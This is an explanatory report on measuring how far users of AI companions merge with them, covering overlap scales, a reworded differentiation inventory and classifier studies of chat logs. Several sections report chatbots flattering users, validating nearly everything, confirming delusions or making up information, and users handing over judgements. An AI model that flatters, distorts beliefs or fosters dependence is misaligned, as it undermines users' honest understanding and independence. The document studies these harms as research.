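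The IAIS may partly measure "AI identity", which is how far people see their use of AI as part of who they are. Among the employees, the two measures were so strongly related that they failed one standard test for being distinct, though they passed two others. The existing measure of AI identity includes questions about dependence, so a high IAIS score could reflect reliance on AI as well as a changed sense of self.

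For companion users, the bigger problem is that He, Lee and Yao built the scale around students and employees who use AI to study and work. Apart from attachment and dependence, they compared it with measures such as AI literacy and confidence in using AI. In the mixed sample, people with higher scores worried less about AI replacing them. That would be good in a workplace, but we can learn little from it about someone who talks to Replika all night. *Beyond Overlap* leaves the study of companion users to future research and describes monitoring for dependence as a possible but still preliminary use. A tester could reasonably try the four pictures on companion users, replacing "AI" with the companion's name, but would have to check again that the pictures measure one thing.

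### How the circles can mislead

Because the measure is a single question, one mistaken answer changes the whole score. The 1992 figures, a typical spread of about 1.5 points and a correlation of 0.83 over two weeks, suggest that a person whose closeness hasn't changed could easily move one pair of circles up or down, and occasionally two. A change from 5 to 6 between visits is therefore not good evidence that a user has grown closer. Repeating the question on another day helps, as does asking the four questions of the IAIS scale.

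Some respondents also read overlap as similarity, which may not be what the tester means to measure. Some researchers read it this way too. The protocol for *A randomized controlled trial of an Internet-based intervention for eating disorders* uses the circles to assess "perceived similarity and feelings of closeness" between patients and the people supporting them. Beranek and Castillo found that people chose less overlap with a stranger whose survey answers differed more from their own, though this explained very little of the variation in scores. Similarity could matter much more with a companion that repeats its user's opinions. Zickfeld and Schubert asked people separately to rate how similar the other person was to them on a seven-point scale. A tester can easily add that question.

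Other respondents may be thinking of a tool. A carpenter might say that a favourite chisel is part of her without having an unhealthy bond with it. People can feel a similar overlap with robots. *Two minds, one body* (Woźniak, Haxhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which pairs of people each controlled one arm of a humanoid robot. Afterwards they reported much more overlap with the robot and with each other. For the newer study, Woźniak and colleagues changed the question to "How strongly did you feel that the robot is a part of you?" This wording suits a machine that people control like a limb. For a companion, it would blur the difference between needing ChatGPT for writing and needing it for calming down, so the original wording about a relationship is safer. The tester can also ask a few respondents what they were thinking of when they chose a diagram, as He, Lee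 and Yao did.

Finally, the scale may have a ceiling effect, meaning that too many people score at or near the maximum. The employees in *Beyond Overlap* averaged 5.26 out of 7 on the whole scale and 5.6 on the size picture alone. Someone only two standard deviations above the whole-scale average would already be at the maximum. If ordinary office workers score this high, heavily attached companion users may bunch together at the top, where the scale can't measure differences between them or increases in their attachment. The eleven-step scale's extra options near the top should help a little.

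### What a machine, a stranger and a friend score

A score of 5 means little unless we know what scores people give to others in their lives. Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (*Beyond human-likeness*, 2024) asked 42 young men to rate a computer, two robots, a stranger, the experimenter and a close friend. The men had just played rock-paper-scissors against the machines and the experimenter while in a brain scanner. One robot had a human shape, and the other had a forklift and expressive eyes and appeared to sulk when it lost.

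The men's ratings of the two robots did not differ significantly from their ratings of a stranger. Their ratings of the computer, the experimenter and the close friend each differed from all the rest. With 42 people, a small difference between robots and strangers could have gone undetected. Still, a plausible baseline is that people feel about as close to a sociable machine they have just met as they do to a stranger.

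Other studies provide average scores. The average for strangers below is calculated from Beranek and Castillo's counts of how many people chose each redrawn pair of circles. The averages for AI come from the IAIS scale's overlap picture.

| Who or what people rated | Who answered | Average (1 to 7) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An acquaintance | 42 US adults | 2.3 | Gächter and colleagues |
| A stranger known from a card | 644 people online | 2.5 | Beranek and Castillo |
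| A distant acquaintance | 164 US adults | 2.6 | Zickfeld and Schubert |
| A friend | 37 US adults | 3.7 | Gächter and colleagues |
| Someone close | 175 US adults | 4.8 | Zickfeld and Schubert |
| AI in general | 195 Chinese students | 4.8 | *Beyond Overlap* |
| AI in general | 513 Chinese employees | 4.9 | *Beyond Overlap* |
| The closest person in their life | 200 US adults | 5.3 | Gächter and colleagues |

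The similar scores in the table probably don't mean that Chinese students feel as close to AI as Americans feel to the people they are close to, because the students rated a technology that helps them study, while the Americans rated a person. The groups also differ in language and culture. Comparing a companion user's score with an average from another study is risky for the same reasons. Even so, it is striking that the most merged group of AI users in Sahandi and Banks's survey averaged slightly higher than American adults did when rating the closest person in their life.

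A better method is to let each user supply their own reference points, as Jastrzab and colleagues did. Baader and colleagues also asked every participant to rate a stranger, to see how differently people interpret the circles. A tester can ask a companion user to rate a stranger, the person they are closest to, and the companion, which takes perhaps two minutes. Ruth might give the stranger a 1, her oldest friend a 7 and her companion a 6. Colin might also give his companion a 6, but his sister only a 3 and the stranger a 2.

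## Measuring differentiation and loss of self

The circles can't show whether Ruth and Colin can still form and hold a view without their companions, which is the second part of the working definition. Family researchers usually measure that capacity with the Differentiation of Self Inventory, which Elizabeth Skowron and Myrna Friedlander published in 1998. Another questionnaire, the self-concept clarity scale, measures how sure people are of who they are. A tester can give companion users the clarity scale unchanged, but many of the inventory's statements assume that the other party is a human with their own opinions.

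### Answering and scoring the inventory

A first version of the inventory existed by 1991. According to *Toward a greater understanding of differentiation of self*, the 1998 and 2003 revisions refined the items and were meant to reduce people's tendency to give answers that flatter themselves. Skowron and Schmitt made the 2003 revision mainly to improve the questions about fusion. *Measuring Differentiation of Self Within the Greek Culture* (Neophytou, Cepukiene and colleagues, 2025) calls this 46-item version the global standard.

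Respondents rate how true each statement is of them, from 1 (not at all true) to 6 (very true). The statements form four subscales:

- Emotional reactivity is the tendency to feel overwhelmed in emotional situations.
- Taking an "I" position means holding to one's convictions, after some thought, when others push the other way.
- Emotional cutoff is pulling away from people when closeness becomes frightening.
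- Fusion with others is emotional overinvolvement with the people who matter most, so that someone under stress can't express beliefs of their own.

On three of the subscales, agreeing with a statement indicates low differentiation, so the tester reverses those answers by subtracting each from 7. *The Comparison of Self-differentiation and Self-concept in Divorced and Non-divorced Women* explains that answers about the "I" position stay as they are, except for one item. The tester then adds up the answers, and a higher total means more differentiation. Dividing the total by the number of items gives a score from 1 to 6.

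Suppose Colin answers eight of the statements. Six come from a short form described in *The Relationship between Differentiation of Self and Psychological Adjustment to Separation*, and the two about fusion come from *Differentiate of Self Inventory*, a question sheet hosted by the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

| Subscale | Statement | Colin's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I" position | Will always know who he is, whatever happens | 3 | 3 |
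| "I" position | Sees no point in getting upset about what he can't change | 3 | 3 |
| Emotional reactivity | Sometimes feels he is on an emotional roller-coaster | 4 | 3 |
| Emotional reactivity | Is very sensitive to being hurt by others | 5 | 2 |
| Emotional cutoff | Keeps his distance when people get too close | 4 | 3 |
| Emotional cutoff | Wants to run away when a relationship becomes intense | 3 | 4 |
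| Fusion with others | Needs approval from virtually everyone in his life | 5 | 2 |
| Fusion with others | Often feels unsure when nobody is there to help him decide | 6 | 1 |

His scores add up to 21, an average of 2.6. The subscales are more informative than this average. Colin scores 3.5 on cutoff and 3 on the "I" position, but only 1.5 on fusion, where a low score means a lot of fusion. The fusion score is easy to read backwards, so anyone comparing scores between studies should check what a high score means on each subscale.

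### What low scores go with

*The Differentiation of Self Inventory* (1998) reports three studies with a total of 609 adults. Those with higher scores on the inventory had less chronic anxiety, better psychological adjustment and more satisfying marriages. *Differentiation of self* (Calatrava, Martins and colleagues, 2022) reviews 295 studies that used this inventory or a similar questionnaire. Of the 101 studies on psychological health, 67 supported a link with differentiation, 29 gave mixed results and 5 gave no support. For couples' relationships the counts were 39, 12 and 5, and for physical health they were 11, 4 and 2.

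These counts probably make the evidence look stronger than it is. Calatrava and colleagues counted a study as support if the link held for more than half of its subscales or samples, so a study in which fusion predicted nothing could still count. They also didn't average effect sizes, so a tester can't use the review to estimate how much worse off someone with a low score is likely to be. Support was also weaker in the largest studies. Only 8 of the 16 studies with more than 500 people clearly supported the link with psychological health, compared with 54 of the 74 with between 100 and 500.

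Of the 295 studies, 250 questioned people only once. Someone with depression may find it harder to hold a position, so poor psychological health could cause low differentiation rather than result from it. Twelve of the 13 studies that followed people over time supported the link with psychological health. This is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that low differentiation causes the problems.

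Part of the link may also come from overlap between the questionnaires. A person who feels they are on an emotional roller-coaster will score as reactive on the inventory and as distressed on most anxiety questionnaires. If a tester took emotional reactivity as a sign that someone had lost their own position, they could count the same feelings twice, first as that loss and then as harm.

The "I" position and fusion subscales are closer to what Colin has lost, so a tester should look at them first. But they may not be entirely separate from reactivity. *Deconstructing differentiation* analysed the inventory together with another family questionnaire and found that low reactivity and the "I" position belonged to one factor, which it called self-regulation.

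### Fusion and culture

The fusion with others subscale matters most for companion users, but it has also given researchers the most trouble. The Spanish version of the inventory leaves it out. *Differentiation of self and relationship attachment, quality, and stability* could compare Spanish and American couples only on the reactivity and cutoff subscales. A tester who gave that version to companion users would learn almost nothing about whether they can make decisions alone. Oliver, Jódar and colleagues (2022), in *Psychometric study of the differentiation of self scale revised*, have since tested a Spanish scale that includes both fusion and the "I" position, with a first study of 1,445 people.

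The four-part structure doesn't fit equally well everywhere. *The influence of insecure attachment on undergraduates' jealousy* used a 27-item Chinese version with all four subscales. Its comparative fit index, which measures how well the answers match the expected structure, was 0.766. That was above the study's cutoff of 0.7, but researchers usually want at least 0.90. Answers to the fusion items were reasonably consistent with each other, with an alpha of 0.79 in the Chinese version and 0.88 in the Persian one, but this consistency doesn't show that the items measure a problem.

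The content of the items is a likely reason for doubt. The Hong Kong sheets put family matters on a separate scale, and one item on the *Differentiation of Self Inventory* is about living up to one's parents. Where people regard that as a duty, agreeing with the item is weak evidence that someone has lost their own position. Bowen thought differentiation was independent of culture, and Neophytou and colleagues list China, Cyprus, Iran, Italy, Spain and Turkey among the places where researchers have validated it. But Calatrava and colleagues found that 153 of the studies they reviewed came from the United States and 50 from Israel, and that white, heterosexual Americans were overrepresented. Khan (2020) built a multicultural version in *Assessing differentiation of self in multiple cultural contexts*. A tester should use a version validated in the respondent's own country and compare scores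 only with those of other people from that country.

The 46-item inventory is also long for repeated testing. *Differentiation of Self Inventory* reports that an earlier short form drew on answers from 355 college students. Because of that form's limitations, other researchers developed a 20-item version and tested it on groups of 541 and 203 adults (*Item selection and validation of a brief, 20-item version*). This version keeps all four subscales and is more practical for repeated testing.

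### Self-concept clarity

Jennifer Campbell and colleagues published the self-concept clarity scale in 1996 to measure how clearly, consistently and stably people can describe themselves. Someone with firm opinions can still lack this clarity. People rate 12 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten describe confusion, such as having conflicting beliefs about oneself or an opinion of oneself that changes from day to day. The tester reverses the scores for those ten, so a higher total means more clarity.

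Someone with a low score finds it hard to say who they are, or gives a different answer from one week to the next, but the score doesn't show why. A drop over several months is more informative because it shows that something has changed. Starting a new job or leaving a religion could plausibly have the same effect, so a tester who sees a drop should ask what else has happened before attributing it to the companion.

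A high score can also mislead, because clarity isn't the same as independence. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) gives the example of someone who tells Claude about an uncomfortable conversation at work and hears that they were brave. Colin has exchanges like this every evening. He may have a very clear picture of himself, most of it in his companion's words, and he would still get the top score on the scale.

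Role play creates a more practical difficulty, because users may be unsure which self the questions are about. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) reports that some Character.AI users talk to its characters through a "self-insert", a persona based on their real identity with some fictional traits added. The instructions should ask these users to answer as the person they are outside the chat.

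### When self-ratings move towards a chatbot

One experiment has tested whether talking to an AI changes how people describe themselves. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, recruited Americans online, and 92 finished the study. Participants rated themselves on 20 traits, using sliders from 0 to 100, then chatted with GPT-4o for nine minutes on average and rated themselves again. A random half chose from a list of personal topics to discuss, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half chose from impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

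To measure GPT-4o's traits, the researchers had it fill in the same 20 ratings 100 times and averaged the results. They then added up the differences between each person's ratings and GPT-4o's averages. The sliders were apparently converted to a range of 0 to 1, so the greatest possible total was 20.

| Topics | Distance from GPT-4o before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 4.19 | 3.83 |
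| Impersonal | 4.55 | 4.38 |

Only the fall in the personal group was statistically significant. The difference between the groups was also significant, but not overwhelmingly so (p = 0.026). If the topic made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 3 times in 100. People who had longer conversations moved somewhat further towards GPT-4o. In the personal group, 33 of the 46 people said they hadn't noticed any change in how they saw themselves.

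The shift was small, since a fall of 0.36 across 20 traits works out to a little under two points per trait on the 100-point slider. Across both groups, people's ratings moved up or down by about eight points per trait between the two surveys, so most of the movement wasn't towards GPT-4o. Li and colleagues also found that people in the personal group became more alike, with the average distance between them falling from 5.32 to 5.07. But the researchers treated the 1,035 possible pairs among 46 people as separate observations, which makes that result look more certain than it is.

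Flattery could explain some of the shift. Twelve of the 20 traits were positive, and if GPT-4o rated itself as having most of them, then anyone whose opinion of themselves improved would also have moved closer to GPT-4o's ratings. There is some evidence that chatbots have this effect. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments that compared chatbots instructed to validate people's views with others instructed to question them. Li and colleagues found that under 1% of turns in the chat logs mentioned any of the 20 traits, so direct compliments on those traits can't be the whole explanation. But a warm conversation can improve someone's opinion of themselves without naming a trait. Repeating the experiment with a chatbot that seemed anxious or disorganised would help to test whether flattery explains the shift, because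 flattery wouldn't make people rate themselves as more anxious.

The change doesn't count as merging by the definition used here. Li and colleagues didn't ask how close people felt to GPT-4o or whether they experienced it as part of themselves. They didn't measure self-concept clarity either, and someone can come to see themselves as slightly more cheerful while staying quite sure of who they are. The result is still relevant because a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot was followed by a small change of the kind that self-expansion theory predicts between partners. Nobody knows yet whether the change lasts beyond the day or builds up over months.

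A tester could run a version of this with a real companion by asking a user to rate themselves and the companion every few months. If the two sets of ratings converge, the tester needs to check which set changed. Users of Character.AI often define a character's personality in detail before they talk to it, so the companion may have become more like the user.

### Rewording the items for a companion

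Initial searches found no study that gave the Differentiation of Self Inventory to people with AI companions, and so no typical scores for these users or wording tested with them. The closest research is on AI dependence. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, 36 of them on AI dependence, and found that problematic use tends to occur alongside mental health symptoms.

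The original wording is ambiguous for people with AI companions. When Colin reads that he feels unsure if "others" aren't around to help him decide, he may think of his sister and disagree, because he hasn't asked her advice in months, or he may think of his companion and agree strongly. The same behaviour could therefore produce opposite scores, so at least some items have to name the companion.

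The table suggests new wordings for the five fusion items on the Hong Kong sheet and one item from each of the other subscales.

| Original item | Fit | Version for a companion |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a lot of encouragement to start a big task | Good | I put off big tasks until my companion has encouraged me. |
| Needs approval from virtually everyone | Good | I feel uneasy about a choice until my companion has approved of it. |
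| Feels unsure when nobody is there to help with a decision | Good | I find everyday decisions hard when I can't ask my companion. |
| Agrees with others to appease them | Poor | When my companion sees something differently, I drop my own view. |
| Wonders what impression they create | Poor | Leave out |
| Will always know who they are ("I" position) | Good | If my companion disappeared tomorrow, I would still know what I think and want. |
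| Feels on an emotional roller-coaster (reactivity) | Fair | One odd reply from my companion can spoil my day. |
| Keeps their distance when people get too close (cutoff) | Poor | Keep the original, about people |

The items about approval and decisions apply best to AI companions because these items depend only on what the user needs, and a companion can supply approval and advice as easily as a friend can. All three describe Colin's problem almost exactly, so he would agree with them, while Ruth would probably agree with none.

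In a marriage, a person who gives in to keep the peace is avoiding an argument or a bad mood. An AI companion usually gives in first, so the user rarely has a reason to appease it. Colin could truthfully say that he never agrees with his companion just to please it, and he would score as independent on the original item even though he has never had to maintain a view the companion disputed. The reworded item is better, but it still works only if the companion sometimes disagrees, so it helps to ask when that last happened and what the user did next.

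Oliver and colleagues' scale has a fifth dimension, dominance over others. A user may always get their way with an AI companion, but dominating something that doesn't mind isn't obviously harmful. A tester would learn more by asking whether the user has become less patient with people who disagree.

The item about impressions fails for a similar reason. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* notes that some people prefer to tell a chatbot about embarrassing or very personal matters, partly because it doesn't judge them. These users would rarely worry about the impression they make on it, even if they depended on it heavily.

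The cutoff items should keep their original wording, which refers to other people, because the danger is that the user withdraws from people. Someone who backs away when friends get too close may find a companion comfortable for that reason. If the items referred to the companion instead, this person would appear to have no trouble with closeness.

The form should also include a few statements that describe independence, such as "I sometimes decide against my companion's advice." Most of the reworded items describe dependence, so a respondent who tends to agree with everything would look fused. The instructions on the Hong Kong sheet are to give a best guess when an item doesn't apply. A companion user's guess about a situation that has never arisen is weak evidence, so the form should offer "this hasn't happened" as an answer. The tester then has to check the new version from scratch, with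 interviews and a factor analysis.

### Who is at risk and what is happening now

The original inventory covers relationships with people in general because Bowen regarded differentiation as a trait that settles in early adulthood and changes only under long stress, after major events or in therapy. The reworded items measure a state, namely how someone is currently managing in one relationship. A low score on the original might identify people who are likely to lose themselves in a companion, while a low score on the reworded items suggests that this is already happening. Both uses are plausible, but neither has been tested on companion users.

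Giving both forms lets the tester compare the scores. Suppose Colin averages 2 on the companion items and 4.5 on the original inventory. He manages well with most people but has trouble in this one relationship, so changing how he uses the companion might be enough. If he averages 2 on both, he probably leans on everyone this way. Without the companion, he might just lean on his sister instead, so therapy aimed at differentiation makes more sense. Someone who scores 2 on the original and 5 on the companion items has no problem with the companion yet, but is worth testing again later.

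The comparison assumes the trait is reasonably stable, and there is little evidence for that. Calatrava and colleagues found only one study that tested its stability, over five years, with mixed results. A companion might also change the trait. If Colin first takes the original inventory two years into the relationship, his general score may already reflect two years of asking the companion before he decides. The best time to give the inventory is before someone starts using a companion, which is possible in a trial that assigns people to one but rarely in a clinic.

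Both forms also depend on what the user notices. Calatrava and colleagues note that research on differentiation has relied entirely on self-report questionnaires, and they recommend adding reports from partners and clinicians. A sister or flatmate could answer the decision items about Colin. The tester could also ask him to spend a weekend writing down each small decision before he consults his companion. Whether he can write down a decision and act on it matters more than how often he changes his mind after consulting it. A companion that approves of nearly everything will seldom change his mind, so a count of changed decisions would make him look independent.

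## Looking for signs of merging in conversation records

Colin may not notice how often he consults his companion, or may be too embarrassed to admit it on a questionnaire. But the app records every exchange, and his messages could contain signs of merging that he wouldn't report.

Companies hold the conversation records but usually know little else about their users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* that ChatGPT collects little of the background information researchers would want, such as gender or earlier experience with AI. Outside researchers can hand out questionnaires but rarely see the conversations. Lindahl (2026) reports in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* that a team at Carnegie Mellon University is using court documents and simulated conversations instead. Other researchers ask users to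 donate their logs.

### From a sign to an error rate

A tester who wants to find out from logs whether people can function without their AI first has to define what to look for. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines reliance mainly by what happens when the AI is unavailable.

The tester then writes a rubric, a set of instructions for rating a conversation. Sharma and colleagues used four levels. At "none", the AI is one tool among many. "Mild" covers habitual checking or some discomfort without the AI, "moderate" covers distress and difficulty functioning, and "severe" means the user can't function without it. The rubric also lists things that aren't evidence of dependency, such as long conversations and sharing vulnerable details. To find the boundaries between levels, a researcher rated examples invented by a language model.

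Next, a language model rates each conversation using the rubric. Doing this for 1.5 million conversations is expensive, so Sharma and colleagues first had a cheaper model remove clearly irrelevant ones, such as coding help, which left about 7%. In a separate test, the cheaper model wrongly removed 12% of the conversations that the main model rated moderate or severe on at least one rubric, so the published rates may be slightly too low.

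Finally, people have to check the labels. One person rated 50 conversations on seven rubrics, for a total of 350 ratings. The main model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a loose test, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass it for every rating except "severe".

This check also can't show how many of the severe labels are wrong. Suppose severe attachment occurs in 1 in 1,200 conversations, and the model wrongly applies the label to 1 in 1,000 of the others. More than half of its severe labels would be wrong, and a check of 50 conversations would probably not reveal this. A tester should have people read a sample of the conversations labeled severe, to see how many labels are right, and a much larger sample of the rest, to estimate how many severe cases the model misses.

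### OpenAI's search for emotional cues

Phang and colleagues, from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran 25 classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. Each classifier prompts a language model to answer one question about a conversation. Five cover the broad themes of loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem, and potential dependence on ChatGPT for emotional support or validation. The other 20 are narrower. One detects whether the user expresses affection, and another whether ChatGPT calls the user by a pet name.

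The researchers studied people who talked to ChatGPT aloud in its Advanced Voice Mode. They compared a random sample with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of that mode on at least one day. Power users' conversations triggered every classifier more often. Among about 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the typical user triggered most classifiers in under 1% of conversations or never, but a few users triggered some classifiers in more than half. An average across all users would hide these few, whom a tester most needs to find. Among users active on at least 14 days, the rates mostly held steady or fell over time, though they rose for a small group.

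OpenAI also received 4,076 replies to a short survey, but the researchers could match replies with conversation labels for only about 400 people. Those who said they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often, and they sought support and expressed affection in more of their conversations. The labels therefore seem to reflect something about how users see the relationship.

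There is less evidence that the classifiers measure dependence. Only the randomised trial run alongside this analysis included a dependence questionnaire. In that trial, the heaviest users became more dependent and triggered the classifiers more. But people who reported more dependence near the start did not clearly trigger them more than others did.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) appears to contain OpenAI's latest published estimate. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages indicate potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer reported more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so this would be about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI looked for signs such as an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of other relationships, well-being or obligations, so the estimate is closer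 to a measure of harm than of overlap. The estimate is also very uncertain, because OpenAI doesn't give an error rate and warns that small differences in method can change such figures considerably.

### Handing over judgement

Sharma and colleagues, at Anthropic (the company that makes Claude) and the University of Toronto, looked for something closer to loss of self. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. The researchers could seldom tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly rated the potential for each of these. They also rated four "amplifying factors", including attachment and reliance, which they expected to make disempowerment more likely.

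The conversations took place on Claude.ai during one week in December 2025. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the model rated | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Handing over value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's view of right and wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
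| Handing over actions | The user leaves many decisions to the AI, in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |
| Attachment | The user no longer knows who they are without the AI | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without the AI | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to the AI as a master, parent or god | 1 in 3,900 |
| Vulnerability | The user is in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |

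These are shares of conversations, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's 0.15% of users. The model classified about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as having moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

Both attachment and reliance were associated with more potential for disempowerment. Among conversations with that potential, those with higher levels of attachment more often showed signs that the user had actually adopted a false belief or acted against their values. This fits the working definition used here, in which the bond and the loss of an independent position are separate but can occur together. However, the same model rated everything from the same text, so a dramatic conversation could have received higher ratings on several measures at once.

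These ratings measure loss of self better than hours of use do. A ranking by hours would probably put Ruth, who talks to her companion most evenings, above Colin, whose questions are brief. The rubric for actions gives a higher rating to someone who repeatedly asks what to do and accepts the answer than to someone who pushes back. Ruth tells her companion when it is wrong, which would lower her rating, much as it would count in her favour on the "I" position subscale.

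But Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person, regardless of what the person is able to do. Someone who has an AI write a difficult message might still be able to write it alone, whereas the working definition requires that they no longer can. The reliance rubric covers this loss of ability directly. The rubric for actions covers it partly, since its signs of a severe case include being unable to make basic decisions without the AI.

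The study also suggests that asking users whether they are satisfied won't reveal the problem, because people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, but people who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations highly. Most users had asked for the judgements and scripts they received, as Colin does.

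### Which signs have evidence behind them

*From Reliance to Overreliance*, a November 2026 study, labelled a much smaller set of conversations with AI companions. Emotional deference was among the most common signs it found. Users showing this sign let the AI settle emotional questions, such as whether they are "overthinking" a concern. The table combines this study with the Claude study and adds invented examples from Colin.

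| Sign | How it might look in Colin's log | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what one should feel | "Am I angry with her, or just tired?" | Common in companion conversations |
| Adopting the AI's verdict on other people | He calls his sister manipulative after the companion does | Common in Claude conversations where users handed over value judgements |
| Sending the AI's words as one's own | He sends his sister the companion's draft unchanged | Common in Claude conversations where users handed over actions, and some regretted it |
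| Being unable to decide without the AI | "I can't choose until you tell me" | Found in severe cases of reliance on Claude |
| Saying that only the AI meets one's needs | "Nobody else gets me" | Found in 6.9% of companion conversations |
| Saying "we" | "We don't trust my new manager" | Conjecture for AI companions |

The evidence is strongest for sending the AI's words, because some users who sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and said they should have trusted their intuition. Such cases are rare, and signs that a user had acted against their values appeared in only 0.018% of conversations. Getting help with wording is normal, and someone writing to a landlord in a second language may have good reason to send a draft unchanged. Sending a draft unchanged is stronger evidence of merging when the message is personal and the user does it nearly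 every time.

A verdict on another person counts as a sign of merging only if the companion reached it first. If Colin had already called his sister manipulative and the companion had agreed, the opinion would still have been his own, even if it was unfair. Similarly, Sharma and colleagues' rubric doesn't count it as distortion when an AI only validates a value judgement the user already holds. A tester therefore has to record who expressed the verdict first, which a word count can't show.

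In relationships between people, those with more self-other overlap use more plural pronouns, such as "we". This may not hold with AI, because people also say "we" to an assistant while fixing a spreadsheet. A tester who counts "we" as a sign of merging should include only statements about the user's life and opinions, and treat the result as exploratory.

Counting the people who show each of these signs is better than counting how often the signs appear. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, distress about attachment appeared 27 times but in only two conversations.

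Neither Phang and colleagues nor Sharma and colleagues gave users an overlap scale or a differentiation inventory, so we don't know whether people with these signs would choose heavily overlapping circles. Researchers could find out by asking volunteers to share their logs and complete the circles and the reworded fusion items. For now, the signs are most useful for deciding what to ask a user about.

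### Role-play and missing context

Someone who calls an AI "Master" and asks permission to go to bed may have handed over their judgement, or may be playing a game. Sharma and colleagues excluded role-play from their rubrics for beliefs and reliance, but one group of conversations that the model rated severe for authority projection mixed requests for life guidance with creative role-play and pet-play. In a group rated severe for attachment, users described the relationship as real in over half of the cases, which leaves many uncertain.

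In an earlier study of emotional conversations with Claude, Anthropic removed stories and fictional dialogues before the analysis. This makes sense for a general assistant, but on Character.AI the same filter could remove the relationships a tester wants to study, since many of them take place within a story. Testers may get better results by looking for effects outside the story, such as a user canceling dinner with a friend to continue it.

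A log also leaves out most of a person's life. Colin's log might contain a long discussion about whether to ring his sister but not show whether he did. Ruth might ask for advice every evening and ignore most of it. Both might also talk to other AI systems without the tester knowing. Users who regret following advice may never come back to say so, which is one reason Sharma and colleagues consider their counts of actual disempowerment a lower bound.

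Colin's case is also hard to detect because he spreads his questions over many short conversations. A model that rates each conversation separately might rate both his question about a coat and his question about a text message as mild. His problem becomes visible only when someone looks at a month of conversations together. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations in isolation and recommend studying several sessions together. OpenAI has worked on recognising risks that become clear only over time, but so far only for self-harm and harm to others.

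### The privacy cost

People tell companions things they have told nobody else, so reading the logs is an intrusion, even when the aim is to help. Companies have reduced this intrusion by automating the reading. Phang and colleagues stored only the labels for platform conversations. For their main analysis, Sharma and colleagues used software that groups similar conversations and summarises each group, so that no researcher reads an individual user's messages.

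This protection makes mistakes harder to find. In spring 2026, Anthropic (2026) let three outside institutions design their own studies of about 250,000 Claude conversations each. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the resulting categories and percentages. Poorly worded questions produced misleading categories, and nobody could read the conversations to check. The teams had tested their questions on a public set of chatbot conversations, but some that worked well there failed on the Claude conversations. Sharma and colleagues could check their labels against human ratings because they used conversations that people had shared by giving feedback, though those people may not be typical users.

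Studies of large groups can avoid identifying anyone, but to find Colin, a company would have to label his account with something like "severe reliance." That label might affect how the product treats him or interest an advertiser. If users knew about such labels, some might stop discussing their problems in the only place they do so. Colin's sister also appears throughout his log, and she hasn't agreed to have it analyzed.

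A tester working with individual users doesn't need the whole log. Colin could search it himself for the last twenty decisions he brought to his companion, remove his sister's name, and write next to each decision what he had wanted to do before he asked.

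## What overlap scores show among users of AI companions

Researchers have used the overlapping circles measure with several groups of AI companion users, including people who had just installed an app and people who thought of their AI as a partner. Scores vary widely between these groups, mostly as expected if the circles measure closeness.

### Two weeks with Replika

In August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out, Christoforakos, Feicht and colleagues asked 58 people to install Replika and chat with it for at least five minutes a day for two weeks (*Connect With Me*, 2021). Participants rated the relationship each day using the overlapping circles. The average rose from 1.82 on the first day to 2.31 on the last, but did not rise further after the third day. Meanwhile, daily use fell from about 19 minutes to about 8.

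The increase was statistically significant but small, and the comparison covers only 24 people, probably because the others had missed a daily questionnaire. Even at the end, the average score was close to what Americans in Gächter and colleagues' study gave an acquaintance.

Christoforakos and colleagues also expected people who felt more connected to Replika to want less contact with other people, but found no sign of this. More connected participants were, if anything, slightly keener to do things such as text their friends, though the correlation of 0.25 fell just short of significance. The time people spent on their main messaging app, usually WhatsApp, didn't change significantly over the two weeks. The study measured connectedness with a separate 17-item questionnaire, so the result applies to the circles only indirectly.

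A later trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), compared people who talked to a companion chatbot every day for 21 days with a control group who played word games. The two groups didn't differ overall in loneliness or in their relationships with family and friends. The chatbot users' desire to connect with other people rose over the first two weeks.

Both studies are reassuring about a few weeks of light use. But the people who tried Replika in 2020 hardly merged with it, so their results don't show whether someone who has merged with a companion still wants to see friends.

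Connectedness correlated more strongly with how personal people said their conversations were (0.59) than with minutes of use (0.39). A tester who has only usage times may therefore miss much of what makes people feel close to a companion.

### How a companion ranks among other relationships

Established users feel much closer to their companions. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, recruited 101 Replika users, most of them paying monthly subscribers, from Reddit communities about the app. Each person used the circles to rate their relationships with a stranger, an acquaintance, a colleague, a close friend, a close family member, a favourite brand, another app, and their Replika.

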